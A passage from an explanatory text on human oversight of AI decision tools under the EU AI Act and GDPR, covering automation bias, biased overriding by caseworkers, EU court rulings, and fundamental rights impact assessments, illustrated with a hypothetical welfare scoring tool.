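A ratio of 1 means qualified women and qualified men have the same chance of being chosen. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and became fairer the more the recruiters deliberated. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates.

The recruiters may have achieved this because their own searches added suitable people whom the AI had missed. This is more likely than their noticing that the AI had suggested too few women, since Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from them. They also had many people to choose from, viewing about 106 CVs per job on average and contacting about 23 candidates. This is quite different from the usual picture of oversight, in which a person accepts or rejects a finished recommendation.

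The study's main strength is that it records professionals' everyday work. However, recruiters decided when to use the AI, often based on the type of job and how difficult it seemed, so differences between jobs may explain part of the result. The study covers only gender, and it measures who was contacted, not who was hired. Kaya also works for Jobindex.

A third approach is to show the overseer the tool's bias while she decides. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared parole decisions that people made alone, with AI, and with AI plus a visual explanation of its bias. The explanations made the decisions fairer. They give the overseer information about groups that she could not get from a single file, but someone must have measured the bias first.

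These results are consistent with Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, which *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. But when people were already better than the AI at a task, the combination tended to do better than either alone. The hotline workers and the Danish recruiters may have succeeded because they were good at something the tool did badly. The review also suggests that as AI tools become more accurate, people may add less to the accuracy of decisions, even if the tools still treat some groups unfairly.

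### Not noticing, deferring and biased overriding

An overseer can fail to correct unfair outputs in three ways. She may not notice the unfairness, as probably happened to many participants in the résumé experiment. She may notice it but defer to the tool or her employer, as the JRC's interviews suggest some professionals would. Or she may override the tool in a biased way, much as DUO's employees widened the gap between groups when they chose which students to check.

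How to improve oversight depends on whether overseers defer too much to a tool or override it in biased ways. An agency worried about deference might encourage its caseworkers to override the tool more often, which will make things worse if the real problem is biased overriding.

The earlier example of wrongful flags shows how much depends on which mistakes a caseworker corrects. The tool wrongly flags 6% of honest applicants born abroad and 3% of the rest. The share of a group's honest applicants who still face an investigation after her review is:

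Share investigated = wrongful flag rate × (1 − share of wrongful flags she clears)

If she clears half of the wrongful flags in each group, she treats everyone equally and spares many people an investigation, but honest applicants born abroad still face twice the risk that other honest applicants face, 3% against 1.5%. To equalise the risk at 1.5%, she would have to clear three-quarters of the wrongful flags among applicants born abroad.

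Now suppose she finds the papers of applicants born in the country easier to understand. She clears 60% of their wrongful flags but only 40% of those for applicants born abroad. The shares still wrongly flagged are 1.2% and 3.6%, so applicants born abroad now face three times the risk. Every correction was right and the total number of wrongful investigations fell, but the relative inequality between the two groups rose. An agency that only counted her successful overrides would think its oversight was working well.

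### What the abilities in Article 14(4) would change

The abilities in Article 14(4) help with some of these failures more than others.

| Failure | What Article 14(4) offers | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | Understanding the system's limits, detecting anomalies and interpreting outputs: points (a) and (c) | Figures by group, or independent evidence about the case |
| Noticing but deferring | Awareness of automation bias and the ability to override: points (b) and (d) | Time, a manager's support and a reason to disagree |
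| Overriding in a biased way | Nothing specific | Checks on which outputs the overseer changes, and for whom |

A regular report that breaks down errors by group would help overseers notice unfairness. The deployer's duties under Article 26 matter more for reducing deference than awareness of automation bias does, because a caseworker may doubt a score and still follow it to avoid an argument with her manager.

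Article 14(4) has no remedy of its own for biased overriding. Point (b) does not mention the overseer's own prejudices, and she can use the override power in point (d) well or badly. Training under Article 26 could cover discrimination, and equality law still applies to her decisions, but Article 14 does not require the provider to supply a way to compare her overrides across groups.

More detailed guidance could fill some of these gaps. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the abilities into questions for companies that use language models in hiring. The questions include whether overseers can adjust rankings outside predefined exceptional cases, whether the developers use overseers' disagreements to improve the system, and whether overseers know that automation bias can lead to illegal discrimination.

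Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check compliance. An auditor with a checklist can cheaply confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has attended a course. An experiment can show whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly, but it costs far more, and its results may not apply to another office or a later version of the system. Langer and colleagues add that fairness is especially hard to test because it has several definitions, and a system cannot satisfy them all at once.

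Airport screening machines sometimes insert a fictional weapon into an X-ray image to check that the operator is paying attention. A welfare agency could similarly test its caseworkers with a made-up file in which the tool has counted someone's income twice. Such a file could not test whether a caseworker would notice unequal flag rates. But the agency could test for biased overriding by giving caseworkers pairs of files identical except for the applicant's country of birth, and comparing how often they cleared each version.

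### The EDPS on mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has examined why organisations expect too much of overseers. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes 12 mistaken assumptions about automated systems, the people who supervise them and how the two interact.

Two of these assumptions by organisations concern the system: that it will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases over to a person. A welfare tool might do neither when an applicant's declared income conflicts with the records, unless its designers gave it a way to recognise such conflicts and refer them to a caseworker.

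Seven assumptions concern how people and systems work together:

- Automation does not influence human judgement.
- A decision is not automated if a person supervises it.
- The overseer has the authority to disagree.
- People and machines together do better than either alone.
- The overseer has suitable means of overriding the system.
- Explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for a poor system.

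Medical studies challenge both the first of these assumptions and the one about explanations. In one, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, at every level of experience. In another, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate. So experts also make mistakes when protecting one patient's health, although a later test can often show that a radiologist was wrong. An explanation of a system's bias, as in the parole experiment, may be more useful than one that makes a bad recommendation look reasonable.

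A formal power to override an algorithm may have little effect in practice, as Polish job centres show. Between 2014 and 2019, they used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help each person received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared questions from higher authorities. The ability to override outputs in Article 14(4)(d) would not have solved this problem, because the advisers already formally had it.

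The last three assumptions are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it and have what the EDPS calls "fitting intentions", meaning that they want to reduce the risks to the people affected. The EDPS illustrates the last of these with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and sent out debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but performance targets rewarded speed, and many notices went out without a proper check. Article 14(4) concerns what overseers are able to do, and none of the five abilities it lists would give them a reason to act against such targets.

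A low rate of overrides does not prove that overseers are failing. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers accepted the system's rating in 95% of cases. The officers may have trusted the ratings blindly, or the ratings may usually have been right. To find out, an auditor would need to know how many ratings were wrong and how many of those the officers changed.

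To reduce automation bias, the EDPS suggests that overseers could, when there is time, record their own judgement before seeing the system's output. This seems promising for the benefit office, because the agency could then compare the caseworker's first judgement with the tool's output and see whether she kept her judgement or changed it to match. It would do less to prevent biased overriding, since her first judgement may already be biased.

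### Green's critique and Fink's conclusion

Ben Green, who co-authored the 2019 experiment on risk scores, argued in a 2022 paper on government algorithms that oversight rules assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that they can't. As *Humanwashing* notes, he thought the rules could therefore do harm by helping to "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency could buy a poor tool, present a caseworker's oversight as the safeguard and then blame the caseworker when something went wrong.

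Green proposed making the agency responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using it, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public review and approve its case. The EDPS discusses Johann Laux's related proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that overseers may be mistaken or biased. It includes written justifications, limited terms for overseers, collective decisions and a right to challenge the oversight in court.

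The later evidence only partly supports Green's view of what people can do. The JRC and résumé experiments support it, but the hotline workers and the Danish recruiters show that some people can improve on a tool's output when they have information the tool lacks and are free to use that information. Green's argument about incentives applies whenever an organisation relies on oversight without testing it, even if overseers sometimes succeed. Article 14 does not expressly require an experiment with real overseers before a system goes on sale.

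The AI Act addresses part of this criticism, because a provider cannot lawfully treat the caseworker as a replacement for a sound tool. But a provider that assesses its own compliance may overestimate what a caseworker can do and conclude in good faith that its tool is safe enough.

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden University, reaches a more moderate conclusion in her 2026 commentary on Article 14. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, she judges the effectiveness of oversight by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. She warns against assuming that adding a person automatically makes decisions safer or fairer, or that organisations can then relax other safeguards. In her view, people are not very good at checking whether an algorithm's outputs are accurate, but they can listen to the people affected.

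## What individual human review protects

Suppose the welfare agency repaired its scoring tool so that it wrongly flagged 4% of honest applicants in every group. An auditor who compared the groups would find no disparity, but the tool would still flag 400 of every 10,000 honest applicants. Each of them would need someone to open their file, find the error, such as income counted twice, and clear the flag before the agency stopped their payment.

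The strongest argument for reviewing single decisions is that fundamental rights belong to individuals. An applicant whom an agency treats wrongly has a complaint even if the agency treats every group equally badly. In EU law, good administration includes hearing a person before taking a measure against her and giving her reasons. Both duties need someone who can listen to her and change the outcome. An audit of error rates usually comes months later and includes her case only as one of thousands in its totals, whereas a caseworker who cannot see unequal error rates can still prevent a wrong decision in her case.

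### Three claims about fairness

Corrêa and colleagues examine three claims about how human oversight makes AI-assisted decisions fairer. The most familiar is that people correct errors and bias. Their example is software that flags air passengers as possible criminals for police officers, who then decide whom to investigate. They accept that officers may trust the software too much, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. The experiments on biased recommendations support these doubts, although reviewers did better when they had information the tool lacked.

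Another argument for individual review is that it preserves accountability. An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can make it pay compensation, and the threat of liability does not deter it. If a doctor confirms a system's wrong diagnosis, however, a court can hold the doctor or the hospital responsible. The AI Act contains no liability rules, but Corrêa and colleagues expect its division of duties to influence who is held responsible for a mistake.

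They call the third benefit empathy, meaning attention to a person's circumstances, as when the teacher in their example learns why a student has poor marks. But a teacher may find some students' troubles easier to understand than others', and sympathy can then lead to the biased overriding that some of the experiments found.

Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly supports these three aims. One reason is that the provider chooses the oversight measures without knowing much about where the deployer will use the system. The deployer knows this but mostly follows the provider's instructions, and the Act does not require them to work together before first use. Article 14 also focuses on technical measures, such as interfaces, and does not expressly mention organisational ones. This may place too much responsibility on the overseer, whom they call "the last and weakest link in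 the oversight chain".

Their other two reasons concern the overseer's working conditions. The Act treats explanations as helpful, although they can increase people's trust in a malfunctioning system. It also has no rule that overseers must have enough time. Lack of time seems the most serious problem for individual review. A caseworker with 40 flagged files in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, which is hardly enough to compare a score with a bank statement, let alone telephone the applicant. A court could interpret the "necessary support" in Article 26(2) to include time, but an agency can easily overlook that reading.

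### Passenger records and the need for a human check

The Court of Justice of the EU gave individual review a central role in *Ligue des droits humains* (Case C-817/19), decided in June 2022. The case concerned an EU directive on passenger name records, the data that airlines collect with a booking, such as the itinerary and means of payment. Airlines send the records to a passenger information unit in each Member State. Before the passengers land, software compares the records with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. It checks every passenger on flights between the EU and other countries, even without any reason for suspicion.

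The Court considered this a serious interference with privacy and data protection, but it upheld the directive by reading it strictly. The directive already required staff to review each match individually. In 2018 and 2019, these reviews found that at least five out of six people identified by the software were wrong matches. Given these errors, the Court said that the system's suitability for fighting crime "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification". Human review therefore helped justify the interference under the Charter.

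Suppose the software picks out 1,200 passengers and 1,000 of the matches are wrong. If good reviewers reject 95% of the wrong matches and mistakenly reject 5% of the correct ones, they pass on 50 wrong matches and 190 correct ones. The share of wrong matches falls from 83% to 21%, and 950 wrongly matched people avoid further police attention. The 95% and 5% rates are invented. The official figure counts the matches that reviewers rejected, so it does not measure how often they were mistaken.

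The Court also specified what reviewers need. Member States must give them clear and precise rules, and each unit must set objective criteria for two checks:

- whether the person may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime
- whether the automated processing, including its criteria and databases, is non-discriminatory.

Reviewers may not pass on a match that gives no grounds for reasonable suspicion, or one that they have reason to believe is discriminatory. The unit must document its reviews. If a reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result.

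The Court also prohibited neutral criteria that put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Reviewers can rarely detect such criteria from single records, but the judgment also provides for other checks. The unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and the national supervisory authority can audit them. A passenger who goes to court must be able to understand how the criteria work, and the judges must be able to examine the criteria.

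The Court read the directive's requirement that the criteria be "pre-determined" as ruling out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to find out why a program had flagged a passenger. A reviewer would then have nothing to check, and the passenger might lose the right to an effective remedy.

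This part of the ruling interprets one directive and does not ban machine learning elsewhere. A model that developers train once and then freeze may fall outside the ruling's wording, because it does not change its own criteria in use. The concern about opacity still applies to such a model. The AI Act is less strict on this point and allows opaque systems in high-risk uses, but only if the overseer can interpret their output correctly.

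### When a score is already the decision

The passenger records directive also prohibits authorities from basing a decision that seriously affects someone solely on automated processing. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, contains a similar rule for most other fields. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

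Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which Corrêa and colleagues discuss, human involvement counts only if the person has "the authority and competence to change the decision", and anything less is a "token gesture". This rule is meant to stop organisations from avoiding Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice of the EU dealt with a different way of avoiding the rule. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked what data it held on her, SCHUFA told her the score and explained its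 method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was plainly automated. The effects were significant enough because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. When a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself an automated decision, even though the bank formally decides later.

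The Court reached this result partly to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the scoring company would not have had to explain its logic to the woman, and the bank could not have done so because it generally would not know that logic. SCHUFA's scoring is therefore prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies, and people do not have to invoke the prohibition individually.

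The answer therefore depends on how heavily the bank relies on the score. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores is close to the situation in the judgment, but one that refuses 60 after looking at payslips and savings probably is not. The Court set no threshold and did not define meaningful human involvement. Corrêa and colleagues read the judgment as requiring involvement that can influence the outcome. That is a reasonable inference, although the Court ruled on the score and not on the work of the bank's staff.

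The same reasoning could apply to the benefit office. If caseworkers open an investigation for nearly every flag and the agency withholds payment in the meantime, the flag largely determines whether an applicant can pay her rent that month. The agency could reply that *SCHUFA* involved a separate scoring company and that its own caseworkers can clear any flag. That reply would be more convincing if caseworkers regularly cleared flags. Otherwise the agency would need a law that authorised automated flagging and contained suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a possible subject for such a law.

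Article 22 may soon change. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend both the AI Act and the GDPR. The AI Act amendments are now law, but the GDPR amendments are not. The Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which the law allows solely automated decisions. This would change little in practice, since the Court already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions. A second change would matter more, because it would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision.

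The Council agreed its position on the GDPR proposal on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It will next negotiate with the Parliament, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until new rules apply, the Court's interpretation of Article 22 in *SCHUFA* still holds.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires individual review for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which identifies people by comparing, for example, a face on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that a person is who she claims to be, such as passport gates.

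The rule suits its purpose because a false match is a harm that one person can often detect, and the check comes before anybody makes an arrest. A second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 100 of every 1,000 false matches. If their mistakes are independent, only about 10 get past both. But face recognition tends to confuse people who look alike, and a close resemblance may also mislead both reviewers. If both wrongly accept the same 100 matches, the second reviewer catches none of the first reviewer's mistakes.

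A second check also leads to more correct matches being rejected. If each reviewer mistakenly rejects 50 of every 1,000 correct matches, two independent reviewers together will reject about 98. This can delay an urgent search, which may help to explain why the second half of the paragraph, in the European Commission's consolidated text, exempts systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the two-person requirement where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

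The legislature thus allowed exceptions in the fields where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. An exception applies only if a law provides for it, so a police force cannot decide for itself that it is too busy for a second check. The rest of Article 14 still applies, so someone must be able to disregard a match, but this is weaker than a rule that nobody may act until two people have agreed.

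### A step in the decision or a correction from outside

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes this difference in terms of what happens if the person does nothing. If the process stops, the person is a "gate", a necessary step in every decision. If it continues, the person is a "switch", who is outside the process and can correct it. A benefits caseworker is a gate if no investigation opens until she signs, and a switch if every flag opens an investigation unless she cancels it. The nurse with the infusion pump is a switch, because the pump keeps running while she attends to another patient.

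Baum and Laux argue that the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR naturally calls for a gate, while Article 14 of the AI Act calls for a switch. In their sense, an overseer must also be prepared and able to intervene, so a caseworker who signs every flag without reading it is a gate but not an overseer. They therefore think that Article 14, if implemented well, may protect people better than a formal human step under Article 22. This is their interpretation, and a court could disagree.

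For most high-risk AI systems, the Act requires oversight that can correct a running system, but leaves open whether a person reviews each decision. Under Article 14(4), the overseer must be able to disregard an output "in any particular situation", which does not require her to examine every output. Article 14(5) is the exception, since it requires two people to confirm a result before the deployer acts on it. A provider can also choose to require individual review as an oversight measure, for instance by having caseworkers read the whole file before any investigation.

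The AI Act and the GDPR therefore have to be read together. A tool that rejected benefit applications with no human step could comply with Article 14 of the AI Act if a trained overseer monitored it and could step in. Article 22 of the GDPR would still prohibit those rejections unless an exception applied. An agency whose caseworkers decided every case carefully would satisfy Article 22, but it could still breach the AI Act if nobody could monitor the tool.

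In many offices, the caseworker who decides each flagged case is also supposed to notice when the tool goes wrong. These tasks can conflict, because questioning the tool delays the files she has to finish. Baum and Laux suggest dividing oversight into layers, with frontline staff watching individual decisions, someone independent reviewing patterns, and others checking compliance with the law. They also suggest designing systems to show where the reviewer's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. Neither measure removes the conflict, but layering gives the search for patterns to someone who can see more than one caseload.

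### The right to an explanation

Article 14 gives affected persons no powers, but many of them have a right to an explanation under Article 86. This right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

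Unlike Article 22, Article 86 applies whether or not the decision was solely automated, so it covers the ordinary situation in which a caseworker uses a score and then decides. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and other laws can restrict it. The patient with the pump cannot rely on Article 86, because the pump is an Annex I system.

An explanation can improve individual review by involving the person who knows the facts best. If the agency tells an applicant that it stopped her payment because she declared an income of €12,000 and its records showed €24,000, she can point out that it counted the same job twice. The caseworker might never have found this error alone. Having to explain decisions may also encourage caseworkers to work out their reasons before they sign.

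Article 86 does not entitle the applicant to a new decision or a second reviewer, so she still has to use the ordinary routes of appeal. It also does not give her figures on how the tool treats other people. It is unclear whether opening an investigation counts as a decision with significant effects. The broad reading of similar words in *SCHUFA* would help her argue that it does, especially if the agency withholds her money.

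### Legitimacy, blame and the power to change outcomes

Critics object that individual review can protect the organisation instead of the person affected. Green's warning about legitimising flawed algorithms applies most clearly where caseworkers cannot in practice change a flag but still take the blame for it. Madeleine Clare Elish, whose 2019 article Corrêa and colleagues cite, called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, and an operator with little control over a system can likewise protect the system's reputation by taking the blame. The objection also weakens the claim about accountability, because a person a court can hold responsible is a convenient scapegoat.

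The best reply is that this objection applies to powerless reviewers, whom the law does not accept as a safeguard. Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires the deployer to give overseers authority and support. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, review by a person who cannot change the decision does not count as meaningful human involvement. In the passenger records case, the Court required authorities to prefer the reviewer's result to the software's. An agency that denies its caseworkers this power is therefore probably breaking the law, and the agency is responsible for that. Corrêa and colleagues likewise argue that the deployer should specify and test the overseer's tasks, because only the deployer decides how its staff work with the system.

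Abolishing the review would not help the 400 honest applicants either, since the tool would still flag them and nobody would clear them before the agency acted. But the reply depends on somebody checking whether reviewers have real power. As with the police officers who used VioGén, that check requires finding out how many of the tool's mistakes the reviewers correct, so the agency would have to follow up cleared files as well as investigated ones.

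## The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires the welfare agency to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before it first uses its scoring tool. The agency must write down whom the tool could harm, how staff will oversee it and what the agency will do if something goes wrong. Article 27 binds the agency as the deployer, which knows how long a payment stops during an investigation and how many files each caseworker has, while Article 14 binds the provider, which may never have visited a benefit office.

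### Who must assess and who need not

Public bodies and private entities that provide public services must carry out a FRIA for every Annex III system they use, except those for critical infrastructure such as road traffic or the water supply. The Act's preamble gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. Other private deployers must carry out a FRIA only if they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

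| Deployer and system | FRIA? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare agency with the scoring tool | Yes | Public body using an Annex III system |
| City council with a CV-screening tool | Yes | Public body using an Annex III system |
| Supermarket chain with the same CV-screening tool | No | Private employer |
| Private school that grades exams with AI | Yes | Private entity providing a public service |
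| Bank with a credit-scoring model | Yes | The duty covers credit scoring by any deployer |
| Public water company with AI as a safety component of the supply | No | Critical infrastructure |
| Public hospital with the infusion pump | No | Annex I system |

This boundary partly follows the distinction between safety and rights. The legislature exempted medical devices, lifts and power grids, where the main danger is physical injury. But the match is not exact, since a public ambulance service must assess a system that ranks emergency calls, although a wrong ranking mainly threatens lives. Conversely, a hospital never has to write a FRIA for a pump that relieves pain less well in one ethnic group, because the exemption depends on the type of system, not the harm.

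The exemption for private employers is unrelated to safety. A CV-screening tool that favours men does the same damage whether a supermarket or a city council uses it. The Charter binds public bodies more fully than companies, but this is a weak justification for the exemption in hiring, since job applicants can rely on the right to non-discrimination against private employers too. The legislature also accepted that a bank's decisions can matter enough to need a FRIA, and losing a job offer can hurt as much as being refused a loan. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), published by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, names limited scope as one of the article's weaknesses.

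### The six elements

The assessment must contain:

- (a) a description of the process in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose
- (b) how long and how often the deployer will use it
- (c) the categories of people and groups likely to be affected in that context
- (d) the specific risks of harm to those people and groups, taking into account what the provider has disclosed
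- (e) how the deployer will implement human oversight, according to the instructions for use
- (f) what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

Point (d) requires the agency to identify specific risks. "The system may discriminate" would fit almost any tool, whereas "applicants who receive money from abroad may face more wrongful flags" names a risk the agency can investigate. How specific the agency can be depends heavily on the provider, whose instructions must, where appropriate, include the system's performance for particular groups. If the provider reports only an overall accuracy figure, the agency has little basis for identifying such risks, and Article 27 does not oblige it to run its own tests.

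Under point (e), the agency must describe its oversight but does not have to judge whether it will work. The agency could truthfully write that every caseworker has taken a one-day course and can clear any flag. It would not have to add that each caseworker has 12 minutes per file, or that some harms never show up in a file. Still, the document covers both the risks to groups and the oversight measures, and a careful reader who compared them would notice a risk that no overseer could detect.

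The response plan in point (f) is easiest to write for individual mistakes. If the tool counts an applicant's income twice, the agency can promise to correct the record, pay the arrears and answer her complaint within a week. For a disparity between groups, it might promise to suspend the tool and reopen the files of people already flagged. That plan takes effect only when somebody discovers the disparity, and a complaint mechanism is unlikely to reveal it, since each applicant knows only about her own case.

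Article 27 leaves out the questions a court would ask under the Charter. None of the six elements requires the agency to identify a legal basis for the interference, compare the tool with milder measures or weigh its benefits against the burden. The agency could complete every part without considering whether it needs the tool. The article also sets no level of risk at which the agency must give up its plan.

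### First use, updates and notification

The duty applies from 2 December 2027 and concerns the first use of a system. If the agency already has the tool by then, the exemption for older systems gives the agency until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private bank with an older credit-scoring model has no such deadline and needs no FRIA until somebody significantly changes the model's design.

In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment by the provider. An agency with 20 branch offices therefore does not have to repeat the assessment for each one. However, a provider's assessment that describes a typical customer fits a small town less well if the town has, for instance, many seasonal workers with irregular incomes.

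After first use, the deployer must update the information if it "considers" that any of the six elements has changed or is out of date. Article 27 sets no review date, so a tool could run for ten years on its original assessment if nobody at the agency thought anything had changed.

The deployer must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the completed template. The deployer does not need the authority's approval, so it need not wait for a reply. Deployers may be exempt from notifying when an authority has allowed the system onto the market without the usual conformity assessment, for exceptional reasons such as public security.

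Article 27 does not require the deployer to publish anything, but the Act separately requires public authorities to register their use of most Annex III systems in an EU database, with a summary of the FRIA's findings. A benefit applicant could therefore read a summary of the agency's assessment, while a loan applicant has no right to see the bank's. Police, migration and border authorities register in a non-public part of the database and do not have to include the summary.

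### A short assessment for the scoring tool

Suppose the provider's instructions report the same wrongful flag rates as before, 6% for honest applicants born abroad and 3% for the others, and the agency again expects 10,000 honest applicants a year, a fifth of them born abroad. A short FRIA might then look like this:

| Element | What the agency writes |
|---|---|
| (a) Process | The tool scores every new application for housing benefit. A caseworker reads each flagged file and decides whether to open an investigation. Payment stops only if she opens one. |
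| (b) Period and frequency | Every working day for three years. |
| (c) People affected | All applicants and their households, in particular people born abroad, people with irregular incomes and people who struggle with official letters. |
| (d) Specific risks | About 360 wrongful flags a year, some leading to late rent. Applicants born abroad face twice the risk of the others (120 in 2,000 against 240 in 8,000). Some people may not apply for fear of an investigation. |
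| (e) Human oversight | Trained caseworkers can clear any flag and have 30 minutes for each file. They can correct individual errors. They cannot detect unequal rates of wrongful flags. |
| (f) Response | For individual errors: correction and back payment within five working days. For unequal rates: an analyst compares the groups every four months, and the head of benefits must suspend the tool if the agency cannot justify the gap. |

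The last sentence in row (e) is the most useful one in the document, and the agency can support it with a calculation. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 6% and 3%, at the usual significance level, somebody needs the results for this many honest applicants:

Applicants needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 / 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 0.2) / 0.03² ≈ 2,800

A caseworker who deals with 200 honest applicants a year would need about 14 years to see enough for the comparison. The agency as a whole has enough in a little over three months, but it must also wait for the investigations to finish, so row (f) assigns the comparison to an analyst and sets the interval at four months.

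It is less clear whether the law requires the agency to write these sentences. Since the provider disclosed the figures for each group, the agency has to take them into account under point (d). But the first sentence of row (e) would probably satisfy point (e) by itself. If Article 27 requires the agency to name an analyst, that duty has to come from point (f). The argument would be that a plan for unequal flag rates must include someone who can put it into effect, and that "internal governance" includes deciding who that is.

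A deployer could answer that point (f) covers what happens after a risk materialises, not how anyone detects it. It could also cite the Digital Omnibus, in which the European Parliament and Council gave deployers a legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They added that the paragraph creates no obligation to look for bias, but this means only that the paragraph itself imposes no such duty, so it does not settle what point (f) means. On balance, Article 27 gives the agency a natural place to admit the limits of its overseers and assign the task to someone else, but an agency that did neither could still submit a complete form.

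### Parliament's amendment

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment. The Parliament added the requirement in its negotiating position of June 2023, in a stronger form than the final Act's. It would have covered every deployer of an Annex III system, including private employers, with an exception for critical infrastructure. The Parliament's version thus already distinguished between safety and rights, while most private employers were exempted later, in the negotiations with the Council.

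The final Act dropped two other requirements in the Parliament's version. A deployer that could not find a detailed plan to mitigate the risks would have had to refrain from using the system. Larger deployers would have had to involve representatives of the people affected, as far as possible, and give bodies such as equality authorities six weeks to respond.

In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) sees the FRIA as the Parliament's correction to a proposal that mentioned fundamental rights but did not adequately include them in its risk model. Mantelero attributes the Act's limited attention to rights to its being primarily product-safety regulation. Such a law tolerates "acceptable" risk in return for the benefits of innovation, much as early industrial law did. The compromise placed the FRIA within that framework, which helps to explain why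 Article 27 refers to risks of harm rather than justified interference with rights.

The FRIA also has precedents in the human rights impact assessments that companies have long carried out under United Nations principles, for example at the Bisha mine in Eritrea, and in data protection law's own assessment. Mantelero warns that assessing AI is not the same as a traditional human rights assessment. One likely difference is that an assessor can visit and interview a mine's neighbours, whereas the people a scoring tool flags live all over the country and may not know the tool exists. Mantelero calls the lack of a tested method for identifying and assessing risks to rights the "elephant in the room" of the AI Act, and proposes the building blocks of a model template.

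### Rating severity without a total score

Mantelero later developed this work into practical advice in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for researchers with EU funding. It covers planning, identifying risks, analysing and managing them, and the role of participation. The Commission's research department published the note, but it is not official EU guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the method works. The assessor rates likelihood and severity on a four-level scale for each right separately, without using numerical scores or averaging across rights.

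A small example shows why this matters. Suppose the agency rates the scoring tool's impact as very high for non-discrimination and low for privacy, good administration and the right to an effective remedy. If it turned the levels into numbers from 1 to 4, the average would be:

(4 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.75

That is a little below "medium". An agency could lower the figure further by adding rights that the tool barely affects, such as freedom of assembly, without changing anything for applicants born abroad. If it reports each right separately, the "very high" rating stays visible and somebody has to respond to it.

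Multiplying the levels would be no better, since a letter that is almost certain to arrive late (4 × 1) would score the same as an unlikely eviction (1 × 4). The levels are ranks, so "very high" is not necessarily four times as bad as "low".

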